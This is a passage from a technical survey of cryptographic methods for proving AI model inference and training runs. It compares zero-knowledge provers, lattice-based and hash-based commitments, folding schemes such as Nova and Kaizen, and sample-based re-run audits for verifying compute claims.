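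| FlashProve | Forward pass, 400 billion weights (16 billion used per token), 1,024 tokens | Merkle trees | Yes, with large enough margins | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 19 megabytes | One H100 |

Sable and FlashProve are hash-based provers that can handle a large language model from end to end. Xia and colleagues had found none that could. Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, but the two also differ in chip, finite field and software, so the speedup doesn't measure the advantage of hashes alone. FlashProve hides the weights, while Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals a few more entries of the table of weights, and after about 19,000 proofs an observer could reconstruct the whole model.

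Neither hash-based system proves training. Of the five systems, only zkDL proves updates to every weight, and its network is over a thousand times smaller than a typical language model. VeriLoRA proves low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Ordinary training changes all the weights, so the trainer would have to commit to them again after every step.

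VeriLoRA's figure is also for a single training example. Xia and colleagues measured a proving time of 327 seconds for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. A training step on 4 million tokens contains about 2,000 such examples, so proving it at this rate would take one GPU about a week. VFT, a newer fine-tuning system, needs only 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but its developers don't report the size of the model. Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive steps, has so far handled only much smaller networks.

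The trainer may also not have enough memory to make a proof at all, since the proof has to cover every intermediate value. The fine-tuning step that took 327 seconds needed at least 45 gigabytes, more than the 40-gigabyte version of the A100 has. Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes intermediate values, because storing them for 16,384 tokens would take several terabytes.

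### Floating-point numbers

GPUs train networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the chip rounds after each operation. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 8 significant binary digits. Just above 256, it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

The order of floating-point additions changes the result, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time it runs a program. *TAO* (2025) lists several other sources of variation, including software that merges operations. Field arithmetic is exact and gives the same result in any order, so equations over a field don't describe what the GPU did.

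Most systems avoid the problem by proving a fixed-point version of the computation. zkDL multiplies every number by 65,536 and rounds it to a whole number. For example, 0.1 becomes 6,554, which stands for about 0.100006. Anything smaller than about 0.0000076 becomes zero. Gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, are often smaller than that in large models, so a trainer would have to scale them carefully.

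Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model predicted the same next token as the BF16 version 86.3% of the time on ordinary text. Whole-number versions of two newer models lost no more than 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so they can still be useful. But a company that wants to prove what its model wrote has to serve the whole-number version to its users.

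The problem is worse for training, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. A fixed-point rerun of a BF16 training run would end with different weights, which wouldn't match the commitment to the model the company uses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training. The trainer could do the original run in fixed-point arithmetic, which might slow it down or produce a worse model. Alternatively, it could prove the GPU's exact rounding, which takes more constraints and requires the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order.

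### Sumcheck for approximate results

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different solution, a version of sumcheck in which the auditor accepts each equation if the two sides differ by less than a small tolerance. The trainer and the auditor can both use floating-point arithmetic, and the proof establishes that the claimed sum is close to the true one.

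The usual soundness argument no longer applies, because two different polynomials agree at only a few points but can be nearly equal at many more. A cheating trainer can also start with a large error and shrink it a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues limit this attack by choosing the challenges from a circle in the complex plane and bounding how often a polynomial can be small there.

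For a sum of about a billion products, the protocol's calculations need 111 more bits of precision than the final claim to catch a false claim half the time, and 227 more to miss it less than once in a billion times. Ordinary training uses 16 or 32 bits per number.

These figures assume a live auditor. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, security depends on the error of a single round. The paper shows that this error is roughly ε^(2/r) for a protocol with r rounds and total error ε. With 30 rounds, reducing the error of each round to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would require ε to be about 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, and therefore roughly 6,000 extra bits of precision. The method therefore seems much better suited to live audits than to proofs that anyone can check later.

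Bitan and colleagues left open how to extend the protocol from sums to whole computations. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for computations arranged in layers, with an overall error limit that the auditor can choose. The paper also gives a zero-knowledge version, but its messages grow with the length of the secret input. For a training run, that input includes the data and the starting weights, so the proof would not be succinct. Bitan and colleagues note that a complete succinct system would need a polynomial commitment that tolerates approximation.

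### The cost of proving a full run

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a full training run would multiply its cost by about 5 × 10⁵. At that rate, proving a $10 million run would cost about $5 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take the estimate to describe systems that, like those in the table, convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic and prove the entire computation.

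Recent measurements suggest a much lower figure. Xia and colleagues report that proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own whole-number inference, and Solberg puts its cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, proving the forward passes for a trillion training tokens would cost about $16 million. If proving the backward passes cost twice as much, in proportion to their computation, the total would be about $47 million.

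Training a 32-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. On chips that achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rent for $2.50 an hour, this costs about $340,000, so the proof would cost roughly 140 times as much as the run. This ratio is thousands of times better than the 2025 estimate, but it assumes somebody extends Sable to training without losing efficiency, and it leaves out the cost of making the proof zero-knowledge. At this ratio, a complete proof about a $100 million run would cost $14 billion, so the trainer of a frontier model could afford to prove only a small part of its run.

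## Lattice-based commitments as a third option

A trainer can prove matrix products and lookups with any polynomial commitment, including one built on lattices. An auditor can add lattice commitments together, as with elliptic-curve commitments, and nobody knows of an efficient quantum attack on the lattice ones. Lattice-based proofs are usually 50 to 100 kilobytes, smaller than hash-based proofs. But they rely on a more structured mathematical problem than hash functions do, and researchers tested related problems intensively in 2026.

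### The short integer solution problem

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, in which adding any two points gives another point in the grid. For example, given the public numbers 12, 57, 33 and 80, the lists of whole numbers (a, b, c, d) for which 12a + 57b + 33c + 80d is a multiple of 101 form a lattice. Finding such a list is easy, because anyone can choose a, b and c freely and then solve for d. The short integer solution problem (SIS) is to find a list that contains only small numbers, not all zero. One solution in this example is (1, 0, −1, −1), since 12 − 33 − 80 = −101.

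A computer could find this solution by trying all 2,401 lists with entries from −3 to 3. Real schemes use much longer lists that must satisfy many such equations at once, and the best known attacks on them take exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

Miklós Ajtai turned this problem into a commitment in 1996. To commit to the list (1, 2, 0, 2), the trainer computes 12 + 114 + 0 + 160 = 286, which is 84 modulo 101, and publishes 84. Nguyen notes in *Towards Fast Verification* that the commitment is binding if SIS is hard. If a trainer could open it to two different short lists, their difference would solve SIS. In this tiny example, (0, 2, 1, 3) also gives 84, and subtracting it from (1, 2, 0, 2) leaves (1, 0, −1, −1), which solves SIS.

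The public numbers have to be random, because a dishonest trainer could otherwise choose them so that 33 + 80 = 12 modulo 101, as in this example, and use that relation to change its commitments. As with Pedersen commitments, designers derive the numbers from a hash of public text, so they need no setup ceremony. To hide its data, the trainer also adds small random numbers to the list.

Most practical schemes use a variant called Module-SIS, which replaces each public number with a polynomial and sets some power of X equal to −1. If X² = −1, multiplying by a + bX is the same as multiplying by the 2×2 matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so two numbers determine all four entries. Longer polynomials save more space and time, but give attackers more structure to work with.

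### Adding commitments together

Suppose the trainer also commits to (2, 0, 1, 1), which gives 137, or 36 modulo 101. The two commitments add up to 120, which is 19 modulo 101. The two lists add up to (3, 2, 1, 3), whose commitment is 423, which is also 19 modulo 101. The auditor can therefore calculate a commitment to the sum without seeing either list. This doesn't work with SHA-256, because adding the hashes of two lists doesn't give the hash of their sum.

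Additive commitments help when a trainer has many claims to prove. If the trainer has committed to 1,000 training steps, the auditor can add up the commitments using small random weights, and the trainer then opens only the weighted sum. If the values for any step break a linear rule that every step should obey, the sum will almost certainly break it too. With Merkle trees, the trainer would have to open entries for all 1,000 steps. Folding, a way to carry one running claim through a long computation, works best with additive commitments for the same reason.

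Payment systems that hide amounts need additivity too, because the network must check that the amounts going into a payment equal those coming out. *Post-quantum confidential transactions*, a mailing-list post, finds that hash commitments withstand quantum attacks but don't allow this check.

### Why the committed values must be short

A lattice commitment binds the trainer only if the entries in the committed list must be small. Without a limit on their size, a trainer that committed to (1, 2, 0, 2) could change the first entry to 2 and compensate by changing the last to 17. The new list gives 24 + 114 + 1,360 = 1,498, which again reduces to 84. A proof therefore has to show that the committed entries are small, which elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments don't require.

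One method is a random projection. The auditor picks random multipliers from −1, 0 and 1, say (1, −1, 0, 1), and asks for the weighted total. With entries from 0 to 3, the total can't exceed 6. The honest list gives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, but the false one gives 2 − 2 + 17 = 17. If the last multiplier had been 0, the total would have left out the 17, so the auditor uses many sets of multipliers.

Adding lists also makes their entries larger. The sum of 1,000 lists with entries up to 3 can have entries up to 3,000. Before combining claims again, the trainer has to split these numbers into small digits and commit to the digits. In base 4, for example, 17 = 1·16 + 0·4 + 1. Much of the complexity of lattice proofs comes from keeping numbers small in this way.

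### From LaBRADOR to Jindo

LaBRADOR, which Ward Beullens and Gregor Seiler presented in 2023, made lattice proofs compact. The trainer divides its secret list into pieces and commits to each one. The auditor sends small random weights, and the trainer multiplies each piece by its weight and adds the results. The trainer then splits the total into small digits, treats the digits as a new, shorter secret list, and repeats the procedure. After several rounds, the remaining list is short enough to send.

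A LaBRADOR proof for about a million constraints takes 58 kilobytes, roughly a tenth the size of earlier quantum-resistant proofs. *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, by Nevado, Kim and Stopar, reports that LaBRADOR can also combine 10,000 signatures made with Falcon, a lattice-based scheme, into a proof of about 74 kilobytes, while the signatures themselves would take almost 7 megabytes. But the auditor's work grows in proportion to the computation, which makes LaBRADOR impractical for a long training run.

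Greyhound (2024), by Ngoc Khanh Nguyen and Seiler, is a polynomial commitment that reduces this work to about the square root. It arranges the coefficients in a square. For p(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the trainer commits to each column. To prove that p(2) = 49:

1. The trainer combines the rows with weights 1 and 2² = 4, and sends the result, (13, 18).
2. The auditor checks that 13 + 18·2 = 49.
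3. The auditor picks small random weights for the columns, say 2 and 1. The trainer combines the columns to get 2·(1, 3) + (2, 4) = (4, 10).
4. The auditor combines the column commitments with the same weights and checks that (4, 10) opens the result.
5. The auditor checks that both combinations agree: 4 + 4·10 = 44, and 2·13 + 18 = 44.

For a billion coefficients (2³⁰), each message would have about 33,000 entries. Greyhound uses LaBRADOR to prove that these messages would pass the checks, rather than sending them directly. This shrinks the proof to 53 kilobytes.

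*Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) reduces checking time by using sumcheck and moving the auditor's calculations from the polynomial arithmetic of Module-SIS into an ordinary field. The auditor's work still grows with the square root, but checking is 12.5 times faster than in Greyhound, and proofs are about 55 kilobytes.

Jindo reduces the auditor's work to the cube root of the number of coefficients, which is about 1,000 for a billion coefficients. It also hides the polynomial, which a trainer with secret weights would need. In *Jindo*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the scheme generated proofs about ten times as fast as PIP-FRI, a hash-based scheme that also hides the polynomial, with similar proof sizes and checking times. Lattices can therefore save proving time even when they don't make proofs smaller.

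The table compares commitments to a polynomial with 2³⁰ coefficients. The FRI figures are estimates that follow the earlier worked example, with a blowup factor of 8 and 100 bits of security.

| Commitment | Size of one opening | Checking it | Resists Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | 48 bytes | One pairing equation, a few milliseconds | No |
| FRI | About 200 kilobytes (conjectured) or 390 (proven) | 5,000 to 10,000 hashes, a few milliseconds | Yes |
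| Greyhound | 53 kilobytes | Grows with the square root | Yes |
| Hachi | About 55 kilobytes | Same growth, 12.5 times faster | Yes |

KZG needs larger proofs for polynomials in many variables, while Hachi handles these polynomials directly. *Vela and Carina* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Carina, a pairing-based scheme for such polynomials, has 452-byte proofs that take 2.81 milliseconds to check. Lattice proofs are still over a hundred times larger than Carina's.

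Other designs make checking faster still. *HyperWolf* (Zhang, Gao and Xiao, 2025) reduces both proof size and checking time to logarithmic growth. *Grand Danois* (Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh, 2026) achieves similar growth, with estimated proofs of 80 to 90 kilobytes for 2³² coefficients. It relies on the vanishing SIS assumption, in which the public numbers follow a pattern instead of being random, so the auditor does not have to process all of them. Cryptographers have studied this assumption less than ordinary SIS.

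### The first lattice-based zkVM

In September 2026, LayerZero (2026) introduced Akita, a successor to Hachi with proofs of 65 to 80 kilobytes, and described it as the first lattice-based commitment ready for production. Lattice Jolt, a version of the zkVM Jolt, is the first system to use Akita. Its complete proofs are smaller than 100 kilobytes, according to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*.

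Lattice Jolt proves over 2 million processor cycles per second on a laptop, or over 10 million using the laptop's graphics chip. The curve-based version previously proved about 1 million. The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* attributes part of this tenfold gain to new code and different hardware. With the same new code and graphics chip, the curve-based version reaches about 4 million, so lattices contribute a factor of about 2.5. Most of this factor comes from using 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones, which takes about a quarter as many word multiplications.

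Lattice Jolt isn't ready for a training audit. It doesn't provide zero knowledge yet, although its developers have promised a paper that adds it. LayerZero's Zero blockchain, which is to use Jolt, hadn't launched when the company announced Akita, so there was little experience of lattice proofs in production.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of a lattice-based proof for a neural network either. A training step for zkDL's network, with 10 million weights and 64 examples, takes about 3.8 billion operations. At one operation per cycle, Lattice Jolt would need over six minutes on a laptop to prove the step, while zkDL takes 0.86 seconds on an A100. Lattice Jolt would also need about 770 gigabytes of memory, at 200 bytes per cycle. A specialised system would do much better, because Jolt proves every processor instruction. Lattice commitments take less computation when the committed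 numbers are small, as weights usually are, so combining a lattice commitment with zkDL's methods seems promising.

Proving a longer run would require recursion or folding. With recursion, the outer proof would have to encode the lattice arithmetic and the shortness tests. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that Renz considers recursion and batching many openings the bottlenecks for lattice commitments.

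### How much confidence SIS deserves

SIS has stronger theoretical support than most cryptographic assumptions. Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances can also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. For Module-SIS, the guarantee covers only lattices with the same extra structure. Practical parameters are too small for such theorems to guarantee a particular number of bits of security.

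Many cryptographers also have reason to look for attacks. ML-DSA, a US standard for digital signatures, relies on Module-LWE and a variant of Module-SIS, and ML-KEM relies on Module-LWE. In learning with errors (LWE), the attacker must recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations with small random errors. An efficient LWE solver would probably break SIS too, since Oded Regev showed in 2005 how a quantum computer could use one to find short lattice vectors.

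Basing a commitment on a problem that is hard for quantum computers is not enough to guarantee soundness against quantum attackers. The usual soundness argument for these commitments also rewinds the prover, which may not work if the prover is quantum. *Polynomial Commitments from Lattices* (Cini, Malavolta and colleagues) gives a commitment with a soundness proof that covers quantum provers. Earlier lattice schemes had no such proof. Anyone adopting a newer scheme should check that it has one.

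### The dihedral coset claim

*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) claimed an algorithm that would efficiently solve LWE and find short lattice vectors. Cryptographers took the claim seriously, partly because Simon's 1994 quantum algorithm had inspired Shor's.

In the dihedral coset problem, each sample is a quantum state that combines two numbers, x and x + s modulo N. The secret s is the same in every sample, but x varies. If s = 7, one sample might combine 20 with 27, and another 55 with 62. Measuring a sample gives only one of its two numbers, which reveals nothing about s.

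Regev connected this problem to lattices in 2002, but the best known algorithm for it, Greg Kuperberg's, takes roughly 2^√(log N) steps. Converting LWE with a secret of n numbers into this problem makes N about 2^(n²), so the exponent is about n again. The slides for *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues) show that this is no improvement on ordinary attacks.

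Simon's claim was refuted in less than two weeks. Daniel Apon, a cryptographer who examined the proof, concluded that one of its central lemmas was false, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) then proved that the algorithm itself can't work. Each sample carries a random label, and the algorithm effectively uses only the leading third of it. Any algorithm of this type that uses so little of the labels can guess the last bit of s with an advantage over random guessing that shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/3).

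Gupte and colleagues released a computer-checkable version of their proof. Bernstein (2026) concluded from it that the ratio of the algorithm's computation to its chance of success is at least 2^(n/9), which is exponential. The episode notes for Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* described the attack as "busted". Simon posted a revised version in October, but the refutation still stood a few days later. The claim therefore gives no reason to distrust SIS, although other algorithms for the problem remain possible.

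A second result from 2026 is correct but is not an attack. Wen and Zheng proved in *Module Learning With Errors and Structured Extrapolated Dihedral Cosets* (CRYPTO 2026) that Module-LWE is as hard as a structured version of the dihedral coset problem. They suggest studying this version because it might be easier than the unstructured one. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum* (2026) calls the result "precise and narrow". The result gives attackers a clearer target, which includes the type of polynomial arithmetic that Hachi uses.

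### HAWK and the contrast with hash functions

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Leiden University (2026) explains that HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice and disguises it. Its security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, the task of recognising that two lattices have the same shape. SIS instead starts from random numbers and contains no disguised lattice.

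Claude found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The attack still takes exponential time, and it doesn't apply to lattice cryptography in general.

However, HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack mostly combined known techniques. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including lattice problems, to rule out better attacks. Hash functions and ciphers are safer in this respect because their designers can make them as messy as they like. A lattice commitment can't be as messy because it needs the structure that lets an auditor add commitments, and that structure is also available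 to an attacker.

a16z crypto replies that hash-based proofs are less conservative than they seem, because many rely on algebraic hashes such as Poseidon, unproven conjectures about FRI, or fewer than 128 bits of security. This is a fair criticism of many existing systems, but a trainer can avoid all three by using SHA-256, proven bounds and a larger field, and accepting a larger proof. Lattice proofs also use a hash for the Fiat–Shamir transform, so they need both a secure hash and the hardness of SIS. For a single proof that an auditor wants to keep for decades, saving a few hundred kilobytes is not worth the extra assumption. Additivity is a better reason to use lattices, especially for a training run with many thousands of steps to combine.

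## Folding and running proofs for long training runs

A training run can have a million steps, each of which applies the same program to new data. If the trainer proved every step separately, the auditor would have to check a million proofs and confirm that each step started from the weights the previous one produced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a fine-tuning system, VFT, that makes a 220-kilobyte proof for each step. A million proofs of that size would take up 220 gigabytes. The trainer can avoid this by keeping a single proof and updating it after every step.

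### One proof for all the steps so far

Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation (IVC). After step t, one compact proof covers all t steps. The trainer combines this proof with the next step to get a proof of t + 1 steps, and the auditor checks only the latest proof. According to *Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, a key feature of IVC is that neither the size of the proof nor the auditor's work depends on the number of steps.

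For a training run, each proof refers to a short summary of the current state:

- the step number t
- a commitment to the weights and to the optimizer's running averages, which help determine the next update
- a commitment to the data set and the current position in it
- the total compute so far, F(t)

The counter starts at F(0) = 0, and each step adds the compute it used, c(t), so F(t) = F(t−1) + c(t). A step on 4 million tokens with 100 billion weights takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁶ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. After a million such steps, the counter reaches 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold.

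The step program has to calculate c(t) from the arrays it actually multiplies. The counter also has to be large enough that a large total can't wrap around to a small one. A total of 10²⁵ takes 84 bits, so a system with 31-bit numbers has to split it into several pieces.

The trainer doesn't have to decide the length of the run in advance. If it fine-tunes the model a year later, it can continue the same proof and the same counter.

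### Recursion and folding

With full recursion, the trainer makes a complete proof at every step. Proof t shows that step t is correct and that proof t − 1 passes the auditor's checks, so the trainer has to encode those checks as constraints. For a STARK with 67 queries, like the one in the earlier worked example, the checks include about 7,800 hashes, or roughly 2 million constraints with Poseidon.

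With folding, the trainer merges the claim that step t is correct with a running claim about all the earlier steps. The merged claim is the same size, and it is almost certainly false if either of the original claims was false. The trainer then proves only the final merged claim instead of proving every step separately.

### How Nova merges two steps

Nova (2022) folds constraints of the form a × b = c. Merging two correct steps in the obvious way, by multiplying the second step's values by a random number r and adding them to the first step's, can produce values that break this rule. For example, suppose the steps are 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, and r = 10. The merged values are a = 42, b = 53 and c = 206, but 42 × 53 is 2,226.

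Kothapalli and colleagues relax the rule to a × b = u × c + e, where u and e absorb what is left over. An ordinary constraint has u = 1 and e = 0. Merging then works as follows:

1. The trainer calculates the cross term T = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − u₁c₂ − u₂c₁, here 10 + 12 − 20 − 6 = −4, and commits to it.
2. A Fiat–Shamir hash sets r, here 10.
3. The trainer merges a, b, c and u by adding r times the second value to the first. This gives u = 1 + 10 = 11.
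4. The new error term is e₁ + rT + r²e₂, here −40.

The merged constraint holds, because 11 × 206 − 40 = 2,226. The trainer can merge the result with a third step in the same way, as long as every step uses the same constraints.

Suppose the second step contains the false claim 4 × 5 = 21. Then c = 216 and T = −5, and the right side becomes 11 × 216 − 50 = 2,326, which is 100 more than the left side. Setting T to −15 would balance the equation, but the trainer would have to know in advance that r would be 10. Any T it commits to before learning r balances a false claim for at most two values of r.

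In a real step, a, b and c are lists with millions or billions of entries. The trainer therefore commits to its list of secret values W and its list of errors E. The next step's program checks the merge using only the commitments, by calculating [W₁] + r[W₂] and [E₁] + r[T] + r²[E₂]. This works only if adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum, as with Pedersen commitments on an elliptic curve.

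In the false example, the trainer ends up with a commitment to an error of −50. If it can compute discrete logarithms, it can open that commitment to −150 instead, and the false step passes.

Checking a merge adds about 20,000 constraints to each step. Kothapalli and colleagues say this is less than a hundredth of what recursion requires with one proof system that has no trusted setup. Their software took about one second on 16 processor cores to process a step with about a million constraints. The merged claim's witness is as large as a single step's, which in this case is over 60 megabytes. The trainer therefore finishes with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows this witness. The proof takes about 25 seconds to generate and is 8 to 9 kilobytes in size.

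Folding keeps the proof small, but the trainer still has to process every step. At one second per step, a million steps of this size would take about 12 days.

Nova's software uses two elliptic curves, because constraints over one curve's numbers can efficiently express additions on the other. In 2023, Wilson Nguyen, Dan Boneh and Srinath Setty forged a proof of 2⁷⁵ steps in a fraction of a second, showing that the original two-curve version was unsound. The documentation for *nova-snark 0.75.0* cites their corrected design, which has a security proof.

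### Kaizen and its successors

Proving training would be slow if every multiplication had its own constraint. One training step on 64 examples for zkDL's network, which has 10 million weights, takes about 1.9 billion multiplications. At Nova's speed of a microsecond per constraint, proving that step would take over half an hour.

Kaizen instead uses sumcheck for each step and full recursion to combine the steps. After each step of gradient descent, the trainer has a commitment to the new weights and a proof of the entire run so far. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per step. They initially reported 22 minutes of proving per step, which was 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and used at least 224 times less memory. Liang and colleagues cite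 later figures of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) for proving and another 218 seconds for commitments. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that the test network was a simplified VGG-11 with 10 million weights, fewer than the original. Even at this small size, a million steps at 1,100 seconds each would take 35 years.

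Sumcheck doesn't use elliptic curves, so Kaizen's resistance to quantum computers depends on its polynomial commitment. Kaizen needs a commitment that can combine many openings into one, which can be built from either curves or hashes. An auditor should therefore treat a Kaizen proof as vulnerable to quantum attack until the auditor has confirmed that the software commits with hashes alone.

A June 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), still used Kaizen as its example of combining proofs across many training steps, but newer systems have better figures:

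| System | Network | Proving time per step | Final proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments | 1.63 megabytes | 130 milliseconds |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds | 165 kilobytes | 20 milliseconds |
| VFT | Language model of unreported size, adapters only | 17–31 seconds | 4.1 megabytes | Under 200 milliseconds |

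*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs from each step. It is about 16 times faster per step than Kaizen, though on a different type of network. VFT proves only the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model, which cuts the number of constraints about tenfold. It combines 10,000 steps into a proof of 2.6 megabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for the separate proofs. A version of VFT that folds STARKs has a final proof of 5.7 megabytes instead of 4.1.

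In all these systems, proving time grows in proportion to the number of training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by proving that the final model is close to the best possible one for its data. This suits simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, but the loss of a neural network usually has many. The method also can't support a claim about how much compute was used, because training can reach the same weights in few steps or many.

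### Running proofs without elliptic curves

Hash-based zkVMs such as RISC Zero's already offer recursion that should withstand a quantum computer, but they prove every processor instruction. One training step for zkDL's network takes 3.8 billion operations. If each operation took one instruction and the trainer split the run into pieces of 4 million instructions, a step would need about 950 proofs, and a million steps would need almost a billion.

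Folding is harder with hashes because adding two Merkle roots doesn't produce a commitment to the sum of the underlying values. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* (Bünz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces the addition with spot checks. The trainer encodes W₁ and W₂ with an error-correcting code and commits to both encoded tables. It then calculates W₁ + rW₂, encodes the result and commits to that table too. The next step's program opens all three tables at the same random positions and checks the sum at each. If the trainer had encoded different values in the third table, that table would differ from the correct one in most positions.

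A few wrong entries could still escape the spot checks, so a cheating trainer could add some at every merge until the table was closer to a false set of values than to the true one. The scheme is therefore secure only up to a fixed number of merges, and attacks exist beyond that number.

Arc, a later scheme for Reed–Solomon codes, removes the limit. WARP, by Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), also has no limit and works with any linear error-correcting code. In WARP, the trainer's work grows in proportion to the size of the step, and the work to check a merge grows with the logarithm of that size. According to a comparison by Fenzi, who co-designed WARP, the trainer's work in Arc grows faster than the step size, while curve-based and lattice-based folding have merge checks of constant size.

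By a rough count, losing additivity raises the size of each merge from Nova's 20,000 constraints to over a million. This assumes Poseidon hashing, tables of 2²³ entries and 67 spot checks, each with three paths of 23 hashes, for about 4,600 hashes per merge. The extra constraints would be far too many for a computation with tiny steps, but they add little to a training step with billions of multiplications. They become more noticeable if the trainer uses sumcheck to shrink the rest of the work.

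Lattice commitments are additive, so a trainer can merge them much as Nova does, if it accepts the assumption that the short integer solution problem is hard. But the committed numbers have to stay small, so the trainer has to split them into digits again at every merge.

Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen introduced the first scheme of this kind, LatticeFold, in 2024. Their LatticeFold+ (2025) makes the trainer's part five to ten times faster and shortens the messages. Neo and its successor SuperNeo, by Nguyen and Setty, work over small fields, and their commitments take less computation when the values have fewer bits. Committing to 16-bit weights takes about a quarter as much computation as committing to 64-bit numbers. Nobody seems to have measured any of these schemes on neural network training.

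### Long chains and large states

A running proof normally adds steps in order, so extra machines can speed up each step but can't work on different steps at once. The trainer can avoid this by finishing the run first, then proving many segments in parallel and merging the results in pairs. At Kaizen's speed, 1,000 machines could prove a million steps in about 13 days, plus 20 rounds of merging. zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, can also combine steps out of order. The total computation stays the same unless the trainer proves only a sample of the steps.

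Proving segments in parallel requires the state at the start of each one. Common optimizers keep two running averages for every weight, so the state of a 32-billion-weight model has 96 billion numbers, or 384 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Saving it once every 1,000 steps in a million-step run takes 384 terabytes. The trainer can recompute the states in between, which takes far less computation than proving them.

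The trainer also has to commit to the new state after every step. At VeriLoRA's speed with elliptic curves, this would take about 83 minutes per step. The fastest hash-based provers could do it in seconds, not counting the hashing.

Folding makes the memory problem worse. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Recursion lets the trainer delete a step's intermediate values after proving it, but Nova-style folding requires the trainer to keep the witness W and error vector E, each about as long as the encoding of a whole step, and rewrite both at every merge. Folding one layer at a time would reduce this memory use, since transformer layers have nearly identical constraints.

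The security argument also weakens as the chain gets longer. It shows that a trainer whose proof verifies knows the witness for every step by extracting the last step's witness, using that to extract the one before, and so on back to the start. Each extraction runs the previous one several times. If it took three runs, a chain of 100 steps would take 3¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Kothapalli and colleagues therefore prove Nova secure only for a constant number of steps, though they know of no attack on longer chains.

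Merging in pairs helps here too, because a million steps then form a tree with only 20 levels. By the same count, extraction takes 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) runs, which reduces the proven security by about 32 bits. WARP's unlimited depth means errors don't build up from one merge to the next. But a running proof built on WARP also has to encode a real hash function as constraints, which a theorem about random oracles doesn't cover.

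## Hash-committed records checked by re-running samples

A trainer can also publish hashes of its training run as it goes, instead of producing a succinct proof. An auditor later re-runs parts of the run and compares the results with those hashes. This takes far less computation than a proof, but the auditor needs access to the weights and data.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed this approach for enforcing rules on large training runs. An audit of this kind works as follows:

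1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of its training program, its random seed and its data in the order of use.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint (the weights and the optimizer's running averages) and publishes the hash.
3. Afterwards, it freezes the record by publishing a Merkle root of all these hashes.
4. The auditor picks random segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
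5. The trainer supplies the data and the starting checkpoint for each segment. The auditor checks them against the hashes, re-runs the segment on an isolated computer, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

For a compute claim, the auditor works out the FLOP in one step and multiplies by the number of steps.

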